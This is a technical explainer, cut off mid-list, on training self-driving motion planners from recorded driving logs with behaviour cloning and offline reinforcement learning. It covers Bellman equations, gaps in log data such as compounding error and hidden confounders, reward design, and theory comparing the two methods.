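# Safe motion planning learned from driving logs: offline reinforcement learning, uncertainty and caution

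## How a car learns to plan from recorded driving

A motion planner is the part of a self-driving system that decides where the vehicle should go over the next few seconds. It sits between perception, which turns camera and lidar data into a list of nearby road users, lanes and traffic lights, and control, which turns the planned movement into steering, throttle and brake. For a long time, engineers wrote planners by hand, as sets of rules or as an objective function for an optimiser to minimise. A learned planner replaces much of this with a neural network trained on recordings of people driving. Training on recordings puts nobody at risk, and thousands of hours of them exist. But good drivers rarely crash, so the recordings contain few dangerous outcomes, and a car on the road still has to cope with drivers who don't yield and pedestrians hidden from view. Offline reinforcement learning,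 which learns to maximise a reward from a fixed set of recordings, is one attempt to learn more from such data than how to imitate the recorded drivers.

Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, divide planning into three jobs. Route planning finds the way across town. Behaviour planning picks a manoeuvre, such as following, changing lane or yielding. Trajectory planning computes the short-term movement that carries it out. Learned planners usually take the route as given and handle the other two jobs together. The main argument for learning is that a cost function that produces human-like driving is difficult to write by hand, as Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards learning-based planning*, and takes engineers a great deal of effort to tune.

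In *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving*, Yun, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran a learned planner inside Autoware, an open-source driving system that also runs on real vehicles. In each planning cycle, the planner takes in the tracked objects around the car, a detailed map, the route and the traffic signals. It outputs a path of 80 future positions and headings for the ego vehicle (the vehicle whose motion it plans), which the control module then follows. The same network also predicts paths for up to 32 neighbours. Each cycle usually has to finish within about 100 milliseconds, but the original version of this planner needed more than 300 on an ordinary processor.

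Some planners output a control command instead of a path. The planner trained in *From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) outputs an acceleration and a steering angle every tenth of a second. A path needs a controller to follow it, and a real car can't follow every path a network can produce. But a person or a safety check can compare a path with the obstacles around it, which is harder to do with a steering angle alone.

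Two ordinary scenes show much of what makes safe planning hard. In the left turn, the ego vehicle waits at a junction, in a country that drives on the right, to turn across the path of an oncoming car. The other driver may slow down and leave a gap, or may keep coming. The ego vehicle's sensors can detect the car but not what its driver intends. In the parked van scene, the ego vehicle drives along a street where a van stands at the kerb. A pedestrian may be behind the van, about to step out, or nobody may be there. A car that never turned and crawled past every van would be safe but useless, so the planner has to take some risk and must judge how much.

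### What a log entry contains

A learning algorithm uses a recording of driving as a list of entries, each with four parts: what the car observed, what it did, how good that was, and what it observed next. Only the observations come directly from the recording.

Guillen-Perez built such entries from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second snippets of city traffic. His observation holds the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration and rate of turning. It also holds ten numbers for each of the 15 nearest road users, covering position, velocity, heading, size, and whether the road user is a vehicle, a pedestrian or a cyclist. The rest consists of 50 points on nearby lane centrelines, ten points on crosswalks, ten waypoints along the route, and eight numbers for the goal, stop signs and traffic lights. That makes about 300 numbers, measured relative to the ego vehicle's position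 and heading. Guillen-Perez sampled the ten route waypoints from the path the human then drove, so they give the planner part of the path it is meant to work out. On the road, a navigation system would have to supply the route, without information about how this particular driver was about to take the corner.

Guillen-Perez had to reconstruct each action, because the snippets contain positions and velocities but no pedal or steering-wheel readings. He used a simple model of how a car moves to compute the acceleration and steering angle that would carry the car from its position at one moment to its position at the next. He then clipped the results to physical limits, since tracking noise can imply impossible manoeuvres.

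Guillen-Perez designed the reward and calculated it for each moment after the drive was recorded, using progress along the route, the time left before hitting the vehicle ahead, and the comfort of the ride. The last part of the entry is the next observation, which has the same fields one tenth of a second later. A nine-second snippet yields about 90 entries.

An entry can also cover a longer stretch of driving. In *Beyond Policy Support*, Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) treat the whole path the human drove over 3.2 seconds as a single action, recorded as 32 positions and headings. The observation includes the preceding 1.5 seconds of the scene, in 16 frames. The reward is the total for the 3.2 seconds, and the next observation is the scene at the end of them. They extracted 744,832 such entries from the logs of nuPlan, a large planning dataset.

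The usual mathematical frame for all this is the Markov decision process. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a tuple

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, d_0, r, \gamma).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the world and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $r(s,a)$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, explained below. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In traffic, $T$ includes everything other people might do, so nobody can write it down, and the logs contain only samples from it.

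### Returns, Q-values and the Bellman equation

A policy is the learned rule that maps what the car observes to an action or a path. It can give one output for each observation or assign probabilities to the possible outputs, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. The behaviour policy is whatever drove the car when the logs were recorded, usually a person.

One tenth of a second says little about whether a decision was good, so reinforcement learning judges a policy by its return, the sum of rewards over a stretch of driving:

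$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Selim and Johansson's team set it to 0.99 per tenth of a second. The discount compounds, so a reward 3.2 seconds away counts for about 72% of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away for about 37%. A planner with a much smaller $\gamma$ would give almost no weight to a collision a few seconds away.

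The Q-value of an action is the return to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \text{then follow } \pi \,\right].$$

If the Q-values were right, planning would be easy: compare the actions and take the one with the highest value. A network called the critic estimates them. It could in principle learn from complete returns, but most methods use a shortcut, the Bellman equation. In words, the value of an action is the reward it earns at once plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does next. In symbols,

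$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T,\ a' \sim \pi}\left[\, Q^\pi(s',a') \,\right].$$

Suppose the ego vehicle, making the left turn, pulls out in front of an oncoming car that doesn't slow down. The ego vehicle earns a small reward for progress in the first tenth of a second, and the collision penalty arrives some steps later. In training, the critic first learns that the moment just before impact has a low value. The equation then lowers the estimated value of the moment before that, and so on back to the decision to pull out. The critic can therefore learn about late consequences from entries that each cover a single step.

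To train on the equation, the algorithm takes an entry from the log, computes the right-hand side with the critic's current estimates, and adjusts the critic so that the left-hand side moves closer. The critic is thus partly learning from its own guesses. Practitioners usually compute the right-hand side with an older copy of the network, so that the target doesn't shift with every update. Selim and colleagues apply the same idea to whole paths:

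$$y = R^{(H)} + \gamma^{H} Q(s_{t+H}, \tau').$$

The target $y$ is the reward collected over the $H = 32$ steps of the logged path plus the discounted value of a new path $\tau'$, which the policy proposes from the scene where the logged path ends. Q-learning, a common variant, uses the maximum of $Q(s',a')$ over all actions instead of the value of the policy's next action.

Two features of the equation cause many of the later problems. First, the next action $a'$ comes from the policy rather than the log, so the critic may have to estimate the value of an action that no recorded driver took in that situation. Second, the Q-value is an average over possible outcomes, so a left turn that usually goes well but occasionally ends in a crash can have the same Q-value as waiting safely.

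### What the car cannot observe

A Markov decision process assumes that the policy has access to the full state, but a car never does. The partially observable version adds a set of observations $\mathcal{O}$ and a function $E(o \mid s)$ that gives the probability of observing $o$ when the true state is $s$. The policy then has to choose actions based on $o$ instead of $s$.

Models differ in what they treat as hidden from the car. In *AD4RL* (Lee, Eom and Kwon, 2024), the state lists the speed, position and lane of every vehicle on the road. The car observes only its own speed, the gap and relative speed to the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in each visible lane, and the traffic density. Distance and other traffic hide the rest, and neither the state nor the observation includes what drivers intend. *UMBRELLA* (Diehl, Sievernich and colleagues, 2021), a planner built on offline data, treats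 human drivers' intent as the hidden part, which the car can only estimate from how they move. The parked van blocks the car's view, as traffic does in *AD4RL*, while the left turn involves hidden intent, as in *UMBRELLA*.

The standard workaround is to give the policy a short history. Diehl and colleagues use an "nth-order history" approach, which treats the last few observations and actions as the state. This produces a larger but ordinary Markov decision process, so the usual algorithms apply unchanged. In the left turn, a single frame shows the oncoming car's position and speed, but a second or two of frames also shows whether it has begun to slow, which is decent evidence about its driver. The 16 frames in Selim's observation provide this history. Guillen-Perez's observation has current velocities but no past frames, so his planner has less information.

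Stacking 16 frames helps with the parked van if somebody walked behind it a second ago, because the earlier frames still show them, but not if they were already standing there before the ego vehicle turned into the street. A fuller treatment would keep a belief, a probability distribution over the things the vehicle cannot observe, and plan with that. Stacking is popular because it takes little computation, but it works only if whatever matters has left some trace in the last second or two.

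### Three ways to train

Behaviour cloning is the simplest method. It trains a network to reproduce the action in each log entry from the observation, ignoring the reward, and uses no critic or Bellman equation. Guillen-Perez did this by minimising the squared difference between the network's acceleration and steering and the logged values. The network picks up whatever habits the drivers had, and small errors can lead the car into situations the drivers never encountered.

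Offline reinforcement learning uses the same entries with the reward included. A critic learns Q-values from them, and the policy shifts towards actions with higher values, without any new driving. The policy can therefore in principle do better than the people in the data, for instance by combining one driver's patience at junctions with another's smooth braking. Levine and colleagues point out that improving on the data requires estimating what would happen if the car took actions the data don't contain. These estimates are trustworthy only within the support of the dataset, meaning the situations and actions it covers well enough to learn from.

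The gain over cloning isn't automatic. Selim and colleagues trained both with the same network on the same nuPlan data. On a set of hard scenarios where the simulated cars respond to the ego vehicle, plain offline reinforcement learning scored 70.1 out of 100 and cloning 68.2. On a random set where the other cars simply repeat their recorded paths, cloning came out ahead, 92.0 to 90.7. The scores moved by about a point from one training checkpoint to another, so neither lead is large. (The team's own method adds a further constraint and did better than both in most of the tests.)

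In a simulator, a policy can learn by trial and error, with penalties for mistakes such as collisions. The simulator can also show what would happen if the car acted differently, but the results are only as reliable as the simulated traffic. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) reports on a policy trained by Q-learning among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule that sets a car's speed from the gap and relative speed to the vehicle in front. The policy collided in 6.5% of runs when tested among the same kind of cars, and in 25% when tested among cars that replayed their recorded paths. Some increase is expected because replayed cars can't brake to avoid a collision, but a policy trained among replayed cars collided with them in only about 9% of runs. The likely explanation, which the paper also gives, is that the simulated drivers always stopped in time, so the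 first policy had little reason to learn to avoid them. A planner trained this way might, for example, turn left in front of oncoming cars as if they would always yield.

All three kinds of planner are usually tested in a simulator. They differ in whether the policy learns from its own driving.

### The datasets and simulators

Most published results come from a handful of sources.

- NGSIM is a set of US government recordings of highway traffic. Lee and colleagues train on its US-101 section, and Diehl and colleagues use the one from Interstate 80.
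- The Waymo Open Motion Dataset holds over 250 hours of driving in dense cities, and Waymax, the simulator that Fu and colleagues built, starts from its snippets and lets a planner take over the ego vehicle.
- nuPlan combines 1,282 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore with a simulator for closed-loop tests, in which the planner's own actions determine what it meets next; Karnchanachari and colleagues let the other vehicles either replay their paths or react, while pedestrians and cyclists always replay.
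- InterPlan, from Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, consists of 80 nuPlan scenes altered by hand to include jaywalkers, accident sites, roadworks and difficult lane changes.
- CARLA is a simulator with synthetic towns and traffic, where researchers can stage whatever they like, including the unprotected left turn on which Diehl and colleagues tested *UMBRELLA*.
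- nuScenes has 1,000 recorded city scenes of about 20 seconds each, and *NeuroNCAP* (2024) turns 14 of them into safety-critical tests by rendering new, realistic sensor images as the planner drives.

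## Checking what the driving logs fail to teach

Driving logs mostly show competent people driving without incident. That makes them good examples to copy, but it also leaves gaps that don't show up in the training loss. An engineer can check for five of them before training: missing recoveries from mistakes, misleading correlations, unrecorded reasons for what the driver did, missing crashes, and other people's reactions to the human driver, which may differ from their reactions to the learned planner.

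### Recoveries from small mistakes

If a cloned planner steers slightly too far left, the car ends up closer to the lane line than human drivers usually were, so the network has few examples of what to do there. Its next output is a little worse and the car drifts further, a problem called compounding error. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that test inputs resemble the training inputs, but a planner's own actions determine what it observes next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total penalty from imitation errors can grow with the square of the horizon (the number of decisions in the drive).

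The argument is short. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the clone departs from the driver's action at any one step, measured in situations the driver visits, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. Over $H$ steps the clone makes a first mistake with probability of at most about $\varepsilon H$. If it can't get back afterwards, it may lose the reward for all the remaining steps, which is up to $H$. Multiplying the two gives

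$$J(\pi_\beta) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \varepsilon H^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $\hat\pi$ is the clone.

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and ten decisions a second, a planner that never recovers spends an average of about 5 of the 100 steps in a ten-second drive off course. In a twenty-second drive, it spends about 19 of 200 steps off course, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the number of steps off course. If the planner can recover within ten steps, the averages fall to roughly 1 and 2 steps.

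Quadratic growth is a worst case, and later theory has narrowed when it applies. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that cloning can achieve a total error that grows only linearly with the horizon. Their result requires a deterministic expert, a single network that is used at every time step and can represent the expert's policy exactly, and a logarithmic loss, which penalises the network for giving the expert's action a low probability. They also showed that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert acts with some randomness. Human drivers look random whenever they react to something the log doesn't record, so the linear result may not cover them.

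Compounding error still seems to matter in practice. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) trained a planner called TFv6 to imitate a rule-based expert in CARLA. They tested it on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes with one difficult scenario each. The best version finished 86.8% of the routes without an infraction, compared with 96.6% for the expert. The team attributes the gap largely to compounding errors and failure to recover after leaving the route, though it didn't measure that share separately. In the *UMBRELLA* tests, cloning had a success rate of zero.

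An engineer can check a dataset for recoveries by plotting the logged car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane, then counting the entries in which it was far from the centre and returning. Human logs will have few, but it is easy to make more in a simulator. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) disturbed their automated expert's steering for between half a second and two seconds at a time. They trained on the expert's corrections but not on the drift itself. With recordings of real traffic, engineers usually shift and rotate the ego vehicle slightly in existing entries and train the planner to return. No driver performed those corrections, so their quality depends on the rule that generates them.

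### Misleading correlations and the car that never restarts

Causal confusion occurs when a network relies on something that accompanies the driver's action in the logs but doesn't cause it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the classic example, in which the training images include the dashboard. The brake indicator is lit whenever the driver is braking, so a planner trained to imitate the driver may learn to brake in response to the light rather than the hazard ahead.

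The inertia problem is the best-known case in driving. A car that logs ten entries per second produces 300 while waiting 30 seconds at a red light, and in 299 of them the right action is to stay put. A network that learns "if stationary, stay stationary" is right on 99.7% of these entries, but on the road it never restarts after stopping.

In 2019, Codevilla's team compared driving networks trained on different amounts of data. They recorded an expert driver in one CARLA town and trained the networks to drive from a camera image, the car's speed and a turn instruction. Their test, NoCrash, has 25 drives for each of three levels of traffic, in familiar and unfamiliar towns and weather. A drive fails if the car runs out of time or has a collision above a set severity. In the empty streets of a new town in new weather, a network trained on 10 hours of driving succeeded in 90.67% of drives and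 timed out in 4%. With 100 hours of training data, the same design succeeded in only 55.33% and timed out in 42%.

A car can time out because it is lost rather than because of inertia, so the team separately counted failures in which the car didn't try to use the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. These also became more common with more data. But in the new town under familiar weather, timeouts fell from 12.67% to 7.67%, and results varied a good deal between training runs. Training the image network to predict the car's speed as well helped, which pushed the network to pick up visual cues such as free space and traffic lights. This raised success from 66% to 90% in the empty new town with new weather.

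Failing to restart after a stop seems less typical of the best recent planners. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) re-ran eight planners on Bench2Drive and measured the share of time each spent stationary. Two older planners, VAD and UniAD, were stationary 47.64% and 45.67% of the time. TFv6 was stationary 19.83% of the time, close to the 20.43% of a rule-based expert, and SparseDriveV2 7.08%. A car can stand still for good reasons, so these figures don't measure inertia directly, but a planner that routinely failed to restart would probably be stationary for more of the time than the expert.

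The underlying shortcut, relying on the car's own recent motion, still occurs. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that takes in camera images and past motion and writes out its reasoning before producing a path. Removing the motion history changed the planned driving distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane, 58.1% of the model's planned paths entered the space the obstacle occupied. A simple linear classifier could identify the obstacle's presence from the network's internal features almost perfectly, which shows that the model had detected it.

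Letting the model replan as it approached didn't help. In 24 reconstructed scenes, placing a stopped car 40 metres ahead raised the rate of frontal collisions from about one in four to about four in five. The model largely keeps driving because it was already moving, a similar error to that of the 2019 planner, which stayed stopped because it had been stopped.

Withholding the car's speed and past motion, the obvious remedy, can lead a planner to find another shortcut. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) left out current speed for this reason. The expert in its data only steered out around an obstacle when the oncoming lane was clear, so the planner learned to treat the car's rotation as evidence of a clear road. When the researchers turned the car by 10 to 15 degrees with traffic still coming, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. Without a speed input, the planner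 also seemed to infer the car's speed from the speed limit, and planned to stop closer to a pedestrian where the limit was higher. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports that a drone's network, when not given the last speed command, copied the measured velocity instead.

Removing all history would also hide whether an oncoming car has begun to slow. One compromise is to keep other road users' history but randomly hide the ego vehicle's past motion during training. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) traces this technique to an earlier planner, ChauffeurNet.

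Before training the full planner, an engineer can train and score a small network that receives only the ego vehicle's state, with no camera images or data on other road users. Nguyen and colleagues include such a baseline on a Waymo benchmark of rare events, where human raters judge the planned paths. The baseline scored 7.31, their full planner 7.76 and human driving 8.10. When a network that can't detect the road scores this well, a good score is weak evidence that a planner is using information about its surroundings.

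Two further tests can be run on a trained planner. *CausalVAD* (2026) sets the speed input to zero or 100 metres per second, contradicting the rest of the observation, to expose a planner that blindly follows the speed input. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes road users one at a time and compares how far the plan moves with whether each could physically have mattered. In the SparseDrive planner, removing a relevant road user moved the plan 9.5 times as far on average as removing an irrelevant one, but in individual frames an irrelevant one could matter just as much. Suppressing the irrelevant road users changed the usual measures of error against the logged path by less than 0.1 metres, so those measures would not have shown this problem.

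### Reasons for caution that nobody recorded

Human drivers use much that never reaches a list of tracked objects, such as a pair of feet under a van, a ball rolling into the road or a nod from another driver. Go back to the parked van. Suppose that in 20% of the recorded passes the driver saw a child near it and drove past at 5 m/s, and in the other 80% saw nobody and drove past at 12 m/s. If the log omits the child, all these passes look alike to the network. Cloning with squared error then picks the speed $v$ that minimises

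$$0.2\,(v-5)^2 + 0.8\,(v-12)^2,$$

which is the average, $0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 12 = 10.6$ m/s.

No driver in the data chose 10.6 m/s. It is slightly slower than the human speed when the street is empty, and more than twice the human speed of 5 m/s when a child is there. With firm braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 10.6 m/s and about 2 metres from 5 m/s, not counting reaction time.

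A network that outputs a range of possible speeds does no better. It can learn that drivers choose 5 m/s one time in five, but not when they do so. If it samples a speed, it picks 12 m/s in 80% of the cases where a child is present. If it takes the most likely speed, it picks 12 m/s in all of them.

Adding a reward can even make matters worse. If one in ten of the slow passes ended in emergency braking because the child did step out, and none of the fast passes did, the log would link penalties with driving slowly. A critic trained without the child in its observations may then estimate that 12 m/s is the safer speed past a van. The child is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that affects both the action and the outcome.

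Simulated data can have the same fault when the expert has information the learner lacks. The planner in *PlanT 2.0* could not observe fences, but the expert it imitated allowed for them, and the planner repeatedly collided with the fence on some rural bends. Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix this problem by changing their expert. They stopped it from reacting to road users and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view. They also made it more cautious where the learner would be unsure, for example at night, in heavy rain and when turning across oncoming traffic.

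With the same learner and the same amount of data, the driving score on Longest6 v2, a set of CARLA routes about two kilometres long, rose from 22.51 to 34.05 out of 100. On Bench2Drive it rose only from 83.56 to 84.94. The expert scored about as well as before, so the gain came from demonstrations that were easier to learn from. However, the experiment changed visibility and caution together, so it doesn't separate their effects, and researchers can't make the same changes to human drivers in an existing log.

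An engineer can search human logs for near-identical observations followed by very different actions. In the van example, passing speeds would form two clusters, one around 5 m/s and one around 12 m/s. The split might just reflect cautious and hurried drivers, so someone has to watch the original video to find out.

### Crashes and near-misses

An engineer can write a collision penalty into the reward, but if the logs contain no collisions, the penalty never enters the critic's training targets, so a penalty of 10 has the same effect as one of 10,000. The critic's estimate for turning left in front of an oncoming car is then an extrapolation from left turns that ended without a collision.

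Useful events are scarce in driving logs. Nguyen and colleagues note that the events in the Waymo benchmark make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. At that rate, all of nuPlan would contain at most about 23 minutes of them. Good driving also prevents many other useful events. For example, drivers seldom have to brake late for a stationary obstacle in their lane, because they react long before that becomes necessary.

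That scarcity affects testing as well as training. Cercola and colleagues searched real recordings for moments with a stationary object near the car's path and found 273, mostly involving cars parked at the kerb. None required braking. Alpamayo's plans entered the object's space in only 2.5% of samples there, against 58.1% in the scenes the team constructed, so testing on the recordings alone would have made the planner look safe.

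If the logs don't show what to do after something goes wrong, the planner continues to drive as it normally would. Gerstenecker and colleagues trained a planner only on successful drives, and after a collision it often kept accelerating, sometimes into a second crash.

Developers can check the logs by counting collisions, emergency stops and moments with little time left before impact. They need a separate count for each kind of scene, because a planner learns little about left turns from a thousand hard stops on motorways. Where the count is near zero, simulation can supply the missing outcomes. In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025) built an offline dataset in the *NeuroNCAP* simulator by running deliberately noisy planners and one that picked paths at random, so the data included crashes and departures from the route.

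Copying such driving would be dangerous, so they used the logged outcomes to train the critic and steered the policy towards paths derived from the original human drives. Their planner collided substantially less often than the imitation baselines. However, it learned from simulated crashes, which may differ from those on real streets.

### Reactions to a different driver

The other road users in a log were responding to the person who drove that day. Suppose that in a recorded left turn, the driver edged forward, the oncoming car slowed, and the driver went. A planner that waits further back may never prompt the other car to slow, while one that pulls out sooner may give the other driver too little time to react. The recording contains neither outcome. Researchers call this difference between the logged reactions and the reactions to the planner "interaction distribution shift".

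The problem is easy to observe in simulators that replay recorded traffic. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes a planner tested in reconstructed scenes. Even a planner that stops on time can be hit from behind if it sets off later than the human did, because the car behind moves off when it did in the recording. But in 31 of the 35 collisions for which the human's timing was known, the planner was ahead of the human, by a median of two seconds. Some of these crashes might not have happened if the other drivers had been able to respond.

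For the scenes that matter most, engineers can check whether the logged drivers took different actions. If every driver waited when an oncoming car was 40 metres away, the dataset has no evidence of how the oncoming driver would respond to a turn. If some drivers turned, engineers can compare the outcomes of turning and waiting, provided the log also records why those drivers turned.

### What more driving would fix

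More data of the same kind helps most when the existing data lacks variety. When Gerstenecker and colleagues left their test town out of the training data, the planner's score on long routes there fell from 28.6 to 13.4. They had repeated other examples to keep the dataset the same size, so quantity alone didn't make up for the missing town. *BPP* (2026) similarly identifies coverage as the main bottleneck for robots that act on their history. Training a network to recover the relevant facts from past images made it perform worse in unfamiliar situations.

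Recoveries and near-misses accumulate slowly with more driving. Even if nuPlan were ten times larger, it would contain less than four hours of rare events at the Waymo rate, so searching a large fleet's recordings for them, or staging them in simulation, is a better use of effort. More logs also add examples of how people respond to what human drivers do, but almost nothing about how people would respond to manoeuvres that only the new planner would attempt.

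More ordinary driving won't fix the inertia problem, because every extra hour adds more waiting at red lights along with the few moments of pulling away. Either the ratio of waiting to pulling away in the training data has to change, or the training method does. More drives past the van won't help either if the log still omits the child, because the network will only converge more precisely on 10.6 m/s.

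## Writing the reward and choosing between imitation and reinforcement learning

Behaviour cloning needs no reward because it learns to copy the driver's actions. Offline reinforcement learning needs a reward for every time step in the logs, so someone has to decide how to weigh progress against danger and discomfort. The critic learns from that reward formula, so any mistakes in the formula carry over into its value estimates.

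### Building a reward from parts

Guillen-Perez, who trained on Waymo's recordings, published his full set of weights:

$$R = \tanh\left(\frac{2\,r_{\text{route}} - 5\,p_{\text{safety}} - 3\,p_{\text{comfort}}}{10}\right).$$

The route term rewards speed along the route and subtracts a penalty for straying to the side. The safety term depends on time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. For a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s, the time to collision is two seconds. The penalty grows quadratically as this time falls below 2.5 seconds. The comfort term adds up squared acceleration and squared rate of turning. Finally, the tanh function squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1.

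How cautious this reward is depends on the scale of each term as well as its weight. Suppose the route term is 1 at normal speed, the safety penalty rises to 1 at impact, and the ride is smooth. Driving straight at a stationary car then earns a positive reward until about 0.9 seconds before impact. At 12 m/s, the car has to start braking firmly about one second before impact, so the reward turns negative just after it is too late to stop. The policy can still learn to brake earlier, because the critic's Q-values include later penalties. But Guillen-Perez's discount factor was 0.95 per tenth of a second, so a penalty three seconds away counts about a fifth as much as an immediate one.

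His reward has no crash term, which hardly matters when the logs contain almost no crashes. Time to collision is more useful with such logs because ordinary drivers sometimes get close to the car in front. However, the term only covers vehicles ahead, so a pedestrian stepping out from behind the parked van wouldn't trigger it.

Diehl and colleagues included a crash term in the reward for their simulated left turn. It gave −2 at collision and smaller penalties, starting at −0.2, over the nine steps before it, so that the critic would learn to recognise the lead-up to a crash. But they kept only collision-free episodes, 1,200 in all, so the penalty was zero throughout the training data.

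### When a high reward means worse driving

Diehl's team also tested planners on the NGSIM motorway recordings, using a reward whose two parts penalised being close to other vehicles and being close to the lane markings. The human drivers averaged a reward of 1.463, UMBRELLA 1.718 and the best-scoring planner 1.781. However, the best-scoring planner crashed in 30% of its runs, while the humans never crashed.

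The extra reward came mostly from the lane term, on which humans averaged 0.642 and UMBRELLA 0.902. Their averages for keeping clear of other vehicles were nearly equal, at 0.821 for humans and 0.817 for UMBRELLA. People cross lane markings when they change lanes, and the reward penalized this. The reward also had no separate penalty for crashing.

Part of the difference in crashes comes from the test itself. The other cars replayed their recorded paths, which were driven around the human driver and not the planner. A more cautious version of UMBRELLA changed lanes less often and scored slightly more reward, but cars behind hit it more often because they couldn't react to it. So this reward is a poor guide to success in this test, but the planners wouldn't necessarily crash 30% of the time among real drivers.

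*DiDrive* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch between reward and success rate in CARLA, using a reward based largely on keeping to a desired speed. In a town with 60 other vehicles, an offline method called IQL earned an average of 3,276 points and succeeded in 33% of runs, while another, TD3-BC, earned only 540 points but succeeded in 72%. The team attributes TD3-BC's low reward to the car alternating between accelerating too hard and almost stopping. A run succeeded if the car lasted 1,000 steps without hitting anything or leaving the road, so a car that never moved would also have counted as a success.

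A planner can also learn to exploit a flaw in the reward. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) studied a popular CARLA reward that gives the car points for matching a "desired" speed, which is zero at a red light. Some of their planners learned to stay stopped through the short green phase and collect more reward at the next red. Many eventually stopped doing this, but the final planners still slowed down when approaching green lights.

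Their alternative pays only for covering the route:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{t,i} - T.$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route covered in that step. Each $p_{t,i}$ is 1 when the car obeys a rule such as the speed limit and lower when it doesn't. A collision ends the run with a small extra penalty, $T = 1$, but the main loss is the reward for the rest of the route. The car earns nothing by waiting and can collect at most 100 points. However, this reward provides little guidance on how to drive. Jaeger and colleagues trained with complete returns from simulated drives and warn that it may be harder to learn from this reward with methods based on Q-learning. Most offline methods are based on Q-learning.

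### Rare, large penalties

*DiDrive* discourages crashes with a penalty of 100 points for a collision and 100 for leaving the road. In light traffic its planner earned about 5 points a step, so either penalty cancels out about 20 steps of ordinary driving. Ending the run after a crash has a larger effect, because with a discount factor of 0.99 the planner loses about 500 points of future reward.

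Penalties of this size make the critic harder to train. Suppose a training batch has 1,000 entries, and the critic's estimate is off by 1 on 999 of them and by 100 on a single crash. The squared errors add up to 999 for the ordinary entries and 10,000 for the crash, so the crash accounts for 91% of the loss. The next batch may contain no crash and pull the estimates back. The Bellman equation then spreads these swings to earlier moments, because the critic trains on its own estimates.

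Guillen-Perez's tanh function limits the damage by capping the reward, but it also makes bad outcomes look almost the same, since weighted totals of −20 and −40 become −0.96 and −0.999. *DiDrive* instead limits the effect of extreme errors during training and averages the networks over time. Removing its whole optimisation method cut success in dense traffic from 85% to 44%, but this also removed several other parts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of stabilising the critic.

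A larger crash penalty doesn't reliably make a planner more cautious either. Noguchi and Yamamoto, working at Toyota, tried three penalties in otherwise identical training. Their planner collided in 46.2% of safety-critical tests with a penalty of −5, 28.1% with −10 and 37.2% with −20. With −20, it also completed less of its route in ordinary driving (34.5%, down from 46.5%). The tests used only 20 scenes, so the exact best value may not mean much.

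### When theory favours reinforcement learning

Writing a reward is only worth the trouble if the result beats cloning. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared upper bounds on how far each method falls short of the best possible policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}, \qquad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}.$$

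$N$ is the number of log entries and $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of distinct states. $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, which is 100 steps when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. $C^*$ measures how well the data cover what the best policy would do. It equals 1 when the best policy produced the data and grows as coverage gets worse.

The main difference is that the first cloning term does not contain $N$, while both terms for offline reinforcement learning shrink as data accumulate. If the recorded drivers were imperfect, more data only makes the clone copy their flaws more faithfully. If the demonstrations are perfect, $C^*$ is 1, the first cloning term disappears, and no method can improve on cloning in the worst case.

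Kumar's team identified three situations that favour reinforcement learning:

- The planner starts in different situations from the recorded drivers, even if those drivers were experts.
- Only a few moments are critical, meaning that most of the time many actions would do. On an empty road, a little faster or slower makes no difference, but the decision to pull out in front of an oncoming car does. Rewards can teach the planner which differences to ignore, whereas a clone tries to copy all of them.
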